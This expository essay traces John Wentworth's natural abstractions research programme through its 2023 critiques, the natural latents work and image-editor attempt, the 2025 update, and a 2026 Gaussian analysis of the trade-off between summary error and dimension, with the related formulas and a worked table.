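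In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, another reader called the plan a decent introduction but asked what would count as success or failure. That was a good question about the spectra, because random weights made a steep fall almost certain. A test that could fail would have required choosing in advance a system, a distance, a noise level and a maximum number of canonical correlations above, say, 0.1.

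### The 2023 critique

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan published the most thorough review of the programme, *Natural Abstractions*, in March 2023. They had discussed the work with Wentworth and shown him a draft. They split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, about minds, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second, about mathematics, is that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system each carry. They treated abstractability as background and considered some version of it uncontentious.

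The review covers the linear experiments in one sentence, which says that the first attempt to represent information at a distance used linear approximations, that this "did not pan out", and that the review would not discuss it further. Jenner and his co-authors were following Wentworth's own account of why he abandoned linearization in 2021. They judged how far the method could reach but did not examine the random network's singular values.

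They had more to say about the small amount of empirical work. Almost two years after the project began, they saw no major empirical tests, although Wentworth had developed the theory to run them. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. They found the lack of tests worrying, and thought that ordinary research on the insides of neural networks was already making progress on whether different systems learn the same concepts. The evidence they collected on that question was mixed. Image networks often learn similar features, but small networks trained on a type of algebra problem had learned different representations even with the same architecture and order of training data.

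Their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, mentions the attempts on the Game of Life and the image generator, which Wentworth had not written up. It suggests that writing them up might make some further experiments unnecessary.

### What the theorems left to the experiments

Wentworth once described abstractability as "now basically proven", but noted that his proofs had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. Jenner and colleagues objected that the claim is specifically about low dimension. In the appendix, they make the same objection to Wentworth's use of the Telephone Theorem, which does not limit the size of the summary.

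Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. Relying on intuitions from physics, he had treated deterministic constraints as though they implied low dimension in practice, which in hindsight he thought was arguably not true in general. His concession makes the experiments more important, because if no theorem limits the number of shared quantities, the case for abstractability has to rest on familiar examples and measured counts. As of March 2023, Wentworth had published singular values only for the random network.

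Jenner and colleagues also pointed out that the theorems describe infinite distances, while useful concepts apply at finite ones. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy. They asked whether there are separate levels of abstraction or only a smooth transition from one to the next. Measurements at a series of distances could answer this. If the number of shared variables stayed at eight over a long range and then dropped to three, that would be evidence of separate levels. Wentworth accepted the point about finite distances and later wrote that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

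Their other major objection was that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Suppose that two particles on a line have positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with variance 1, and that the positions have a correlation of 0.9. Each position then carries about 1.2 bits about the other. But one can equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and its separation, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2] = \mathrm{Var}[x_1]-\mathrm{Var}[x_2] = 0,$$

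so these two variables share no information at all (if the positions are Gaussian). Physicists use both descriptions.

Wentworth replied that the right way to divide the system is by location in space. He argued that nobody has reason to use variables that mix the states of several distant patches, and that changing variables within a single patch doesn't affect which information travels between patches. One critic remained tentatively sceptical, because a centre of mass and the distances from it seem a reasonable description of a large group of particles, and because many small overlapping changes can add up to one that mixes distant patches. A physicist in the comments also favoured using locality, as several researchers do to settle a similar ambiguity in quantum mechanics.

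Wentworth's answer is a good one for the experiments, because he compared spatially separate neighbourhoods, and reversible linear changes of variables within each neighbourhood do not affect the canonical correlations between them.

The physicist also raised closure, which the singular values do not measure. In fluid mechanics and related fields, the most useful property of quantities such as density and temperature is that their present values are enough to predict their future values, at least statistically, with the other variables treated as random. A short summary of the information one place gives about another need not have this property, and the quadrupole of the gravitating cluster lacks it.

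### How much rigour an early experiment needs

The critics wanted more precise claims, more formal proofs and more experiments. Wentworth answered that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to build an impressive case, and that formalizing an idea too early can mean formalizing the wrong one. He ran experiments to the extent that he learned from them. He wrote that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that for the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. One critic agreed that academics often add precision only to protect themselves, but still thought more precision would help Wentworth find true results sooner.

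This is a reasonable defence of informal proofs, but it is a weaker defence of how Wentworth reported his measurements, because reporting the noise variance, the number of runs or the canonical correlations doesn't require a finished theory.

The appendix to the critique proposes an experiment on the MNIST digits. One would train a model of the probability of each image, then train a second function $\Lambda(X)$ to keep as little information about the image $X$ as possible while still making the 784 pixels independent of one another given $\Lambda(X)$. In the best case, $\Lambda(X)$ would contain the digit's value and the handwriting style. A companion experiment would redraw the pixels one at a time, each conditioned on all the others, and check whether a six still looked like a six after many rounds.

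The proposed tests would check whether the mathematics picks out concepts that people recognise. The proposal included a warning that the calculations might be intractable, and that the trained model might assign high probability to images that look nothing like digits. Wentworth liked the ideas and said that his own checks on MNIST networks the previous summer had been similar in spirit.

Another alignment researcher posted a second review twelve days after the critique, and it was harsher about the theory. The reviewer credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection.

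### Natural latents and approximate summaries

Wentworth's main response to the problem of approximation was the natural latent, which he developed with David Lorell at the end of 2023. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth (2024) called poor handling of approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics and wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" it.

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the temperature behind many thermometer readings. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, from the 2026 series on the Gaussian case, uses the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who each watch a video feed of the same room. "What is in the room" is approximately a natural latent for the two feeds because it meets two conditions:

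- mediation: once someone knows what is in the room, neither feed reveals anything more about the other;
- redundancy: Alice can work out what is in the room from her feed alone, and so can Bob from his.

If $A$ and $B$ are the feeds and $\Lambda$ is the latent, each condition has an error in bits:

$$\text{mediation error} = I(A;B\mid\Lambda), \qquad \text{redundancy errors} = I(\Lambda;B\mid A)\ \text{and}\ I(\Lambda;A\mid B).$$

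The quantity $I(\Lambda;B\mid A)$ is the information about the latent that Alice would still gain from Bob's feed after watching her own. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* explains that with more than two observed parts, the latent must mediate between all of them, and any single part must give approximately the same information about the latent as all the parts together.

These conditions guarantee that two agents can translate between their concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob are now two agents who make the same predictions about $A$ and $B$, and Alice's latent is exactly natural. She can calculate it from $A$ alone or from $B$ alone, so it is part of what $A$ and $B$ have in common. Bob's latent mediates between $A$ and $B$, so it must account for everything they have in common, including Alice's latent. Her latent is therefore a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell also argue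 the converse, that if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, then hers must be natural.

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not small differences between the two agents' predictions. One of its authors acknowledged this, although they have partial ways around it. A LessWrong post from June 2024 is titled *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. This limitation is awkward for a theory of convergence, since two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. The reception was still warmer than in 2023. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* thought the post deserved to be remembered as a classic because it describes variables one should expect to find in very different models of the world.

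A natural latent has to meet a higher standard than the 2021 experiment tested. In that experiment, Wentworth looked for combinations of variables in one neighbourhood that carried all its information about another, which is the mediation condition. He did not check redundancy, which would require that someone who saw only neighbourhood 2 could work out the combination's value. The match of 0.996 between his leading directions was between two ways of combining the variables in neighbourhood 1, so it did not test redundancy.

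In a noisy Gaussian network, neighbourhood 2 gives only a rough estimate of a weighted sum calculated exactly from neighbourhood 1. The exact sum has infinitely many decimal places, and neighbourhood 2 reveals only the first few, so the redundancy error is infinite. A natural latent for such a system has to be the sum with some noise deliberately added.

### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell next tried to use natural latents in a product. For three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024, they worked on an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let the user change them. If natural latents match human concepts, the edits should feel like changes to the things in the picture. They chose the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping the editor would either work or fail in a way that taught them something.

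According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, neither happened. The editor "did not work very well", they got little useful feedback, and both came to consider the project "a pretty major mistake". They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They hoped that a simulator that could find its own summary variables at each scale would be far more efficient than existing ones, but by the end of 2024 they had nothing notable to report.

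A commenter asked about Wentworth's more successful 2022 experiment on an image generator. Wentworth replied that the generator was a small MNIST network and that the experiment had worked about as well as the new project. The standard for success was much lower in 2022, when he was satisfied if he could move anything in the image in any natural way. The new project's editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

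Many image generators have leading directions that change a picture in natural ways, as Wang and Ponce found in 2021, so reaching the lower bar in 2022 was only weak evidence for natural abstractions in particular. The higher bar would have been a real test of human-compatibility, because a person's head is a concept with a location and a boundary. But failing to reach it isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, since the experiment took so many shortcuts that nobody could tell whether the theory or the implementation was at fault.

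Readers also questioned why Wentworth worked on image generators when most of the field studied language models. He answered that he wanted to learn about patterns in the physical world, and that text consists of symbols in which people have already done most of the abstracting. One commenter replied that text is cleaner than a grid of pixels and corresponds more directly to the concepts people understand. That correspondence makes text worse for testing human-compatibility, because a network's singular vectors can be expected to line up with words if its inputs are words. A network given only pixels has to learn to pick out objects without that help.

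Interest in the programme seems to have declined since then. When LessWrong users reviewed the posts of 2023, one of the critique's co-authors stood by its objections and still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than their own view. But the co-author had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than before, and guessed that Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentoring junior researchers in a training programme, and that newer research areas had drawn attention away. Another reviewer thought the programme needed to engage with learning theory and ask which abstractions a learner can acquire with a realistic amount of data and computation, since all minds are supposed to learn the same ones.

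### The 2025 update and its critics

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) divided the work into two approaches. The first is to study physical systems and find which summaries suit them regardless of the observer. The second is to study trained networks and find how they represent patterns in their data.

He considered the first approach further along. He listed two main results about physical systems, which he regarded as settled "to varying extents". The first was the Telephone Theorem, and the second was that many places or times must each carry a copy of any information that travels a long way, and that a quantity that also mediates between them includes all of that information.

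Many questions remained open. The theory identifies the variables that should appear in a high-level law, such as the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature, but provides little information about the law itself or the best way to represent the variables. There is also no efficient way to generate a realistic small patch of a system from its high-level summary, because this first requires a realistic boundary for the patch. Wentworth had only some foundational tools for trained networks, and he described the central problem as wide open.

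Both results about physical systems are theoretical. The update describes ordinary physical systems as the theory's source of feedback, but doesn't use the singular value measurements as evidence.

One reader objected that Wentworth generalized from too few examples, like the philosophers Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few particulars to the most general laws instead of working up to them gradually. This reader thought the resulting theory was too simple and lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another reader agreed that the theory covered "extremely toy cases", and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy.

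The measurements have the same weakness, because they cover only a few systems. Measuring many more kinds of system in the same way would directly answer the objection. It would also follow Bacon's advice to generalize gradually from particular cases.

Another comment suggested that people may find short summaries everywhere because they ignore the systems that lack them. Wentworth had asked why nearly every technical diagram consists of a few boxes joined by lines. The commenter answered that human minds can't keep track of many interacting causes, so people draw diagrams only of things that a few boxes can explain. Methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C because of an enormous number of interacting details. A diagram of them would have arrows going everywhere, so textbooks leave it out.

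This is a strong challenge to abstractability as a claim about most physical systems, because the familiar examples (gears, gases, circuits) are the ones people have managed to summarise. But someone else replied that simple rules of thumb might explain why the freezing point is about −98°C and not −108°C, so the length of the summary may depend on how much error one accepts.

The update's main physical example, a box of gas, is also open to dispute. Wentworth argued that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all summarise it by the same three quantities. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that even the step from molecules to thermodynamics involves choices that depend on the observer, especially how finely to divide the possible states of the gas. Both could be partly right, because the physics of the gas determines which quantities survive longest, but how many of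 them an observer needs depends on the precision they choose.

### A trade-off between error and dimension

In 2026 a LessWrong series worked out how the length of a summary depends on the acceptable error when every variable is Gaussian. Its opening post, *Introduction*, argues that general theorems about abstraction are hard even to state, so one should solve the simplest case completely, as a physicist would. Wentworth had started with the same kind of system in 2021.

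The series relies on two older measures of what two variables share, which *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects to natural latents. Gács and Körner imagined two observers, each seeing one variable, and counted only what both can calculate exactly from their own data and agree on. This corresponds to perfect redundancy. Wyner measured how much information a third variable must contain to explain all the dependence between the two, which corresponds to perfect mediation. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 1.2 bits and Wyner's measure is 2.1 bits. An exact natural latent can exist only if all three are equal. In Gaussian systems with any noise, they are equal only if the variables are independent and share nothing, so every useful natural latent there is an approximation.

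How good can the approximation be? The definitions of the errors imply

$$I(\Lambda;A\mid B)+I(\Lambda;B\mid A) = I(A,B;\Lambda) - I(A;B) + I(A;B\mid\Lambda).$$

For a given mediation error, the last two terms are fixed, so the latent with the lowest total redundancy error is the one that contains the least information about the pair. Finding it is a relaxed version of Wyner's problem, whose Gaussian case already has a known solution. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of $\rho$, and that a correlation of $w$ remains once the latent is known. Then

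$$\text{mediation error} = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-w^2), \qquad \text{redundancy error for each observer} = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+w}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a latent that removes all the correlation has no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.46 bits. One that leaves a correlation of 0.5 has a mediation error of 0.21 bits and a redundancy error of 0.17 bits. A latent that leaves the full correlation of 0.9 has no redundancy error, but only because it contains no information.

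Larger neighbourhoods split into many independent pairs of combinations, or modes, each with its own canonical correlation. The permitted mediation error then has to be divided among the modes. In a mode whose remaining correlation is $w$, a small increase in mediation error reduces the two observers' combined redundancy error by $(1-w)/w$ times that increase. This factor is 9 at $w = 0.1$, 1 at $w = 0.5$ and 1/9 at $w = 0.9$.

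It is therefore best to allow more correlation in whichever mode has the least remaining, until the strong modes all have the same $w$. The series' term for this common level is the waterline. A mode whose correlation is below the waterline can't be raised to it, so the latent omits that mode.

The table applies these formulas to a system with four modes, whose canonical correlations are 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

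| Waterline | Modes in the summary | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error for each observer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.007 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.09 | 0.01 |

The system has no single correct number of summary variables. Both observers can nearly agree on a one-number summary, but it leaves most of the 4.2 bits they share unexplained. A four-number summary explains almost all of those bits, but each observer remains unsure of its exact value.

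In 2021 Wentworth tried to separate the nonzero singular values from the zeros, as though the network contained a definite number of shared variables. In the Gaussian theory, a falling spectrum instead shows how much error remains for each length of summary, and the relevant spectrum is the canonical correlations. If the network's noise variance was 1, the fourth canonical correlation between neighbourhoods 1 and 2 was at most about 0.10. Any cutoff above that gives a summary of at most three variables, so for this pair the count of three holds over a wide range of acceptable errors.

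### Losing components with distance

Correlations between two places usually weaken as the places move apart. The *Introduction* combines this with the waterline to predict that shared concepts will lose components one at a time with distance, in sudden transitions, rather than blur. This prediction addresses the 2023 question of whether levels of abstraction are separate.

Suppose the correlations of three modes decay with distance $d$ as $e^{-d/L}$, with $L$ equal to 1, 10 and 100 metres, and the waterline stays at 0.5. The summary then has three components up to 0.69 metres, two up to 6.9 metres, one up to 69 metres and none beyond that. If the permitted mediation error is fixed instead of the waterline, the waterline rises with distance, but the components still drop out in the same order.

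The number of components in the summary changes in jumps, but the information about each component falls smoothly to zero before it drops out. When the second mode's correlation has fallen to 0.6, the summary contains only 0.21 bits about that mode, and at 0.51 it contains only 0.02 bits. A concept can therefore lose components one at a time and still become less precise gradually. Research on the Gaussian information bottleneck, a related problem about compressing a signal for prediction, has also found critical points at which the best number of components changes.

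The components disappear in a particular order only if their correlations are unequal. In the earlier example of a chain that only rotates its variables and adds noise, they would all disappear at once.

The *Introduction* derives its prediction from the mathematics and reports no experiment on a physical system or a trained network. It also says that the universe is not even approximately Gaussian. A footnote to the introduction to Gaussian natural latents promises code, but only to check a different result, about whether latents that involve randomness can always be replaced by deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell had offered $500 for an answer to that question, and the series claims to settle only the Gaussian case.

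An easy first check would be to rerun the 2023 gravity script with the second cube at a series of distances, add the same measurement error each time, and count the canonical correlations above a fixed threshold. As the distance grows, correlations for the finer details of the cluster's shape should fall below the threshold first, and those for its centre of mass last. But the physics of that system is already known, so a more demanding test would use one that nobody has solved, such as a damped fluid or a trained image generator.

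Even counting the dimensions that prediction requires is difficult for systems far from Gaussian. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) call estimating this number "a difficult, largely unsolved problem". They adapt neural networks that estimate mutual information to find the narrowest bottleneck that still preserves the mutual information between two views of a system. Their question is close to Wentworth's original one, but they don't assume that everything is linear.
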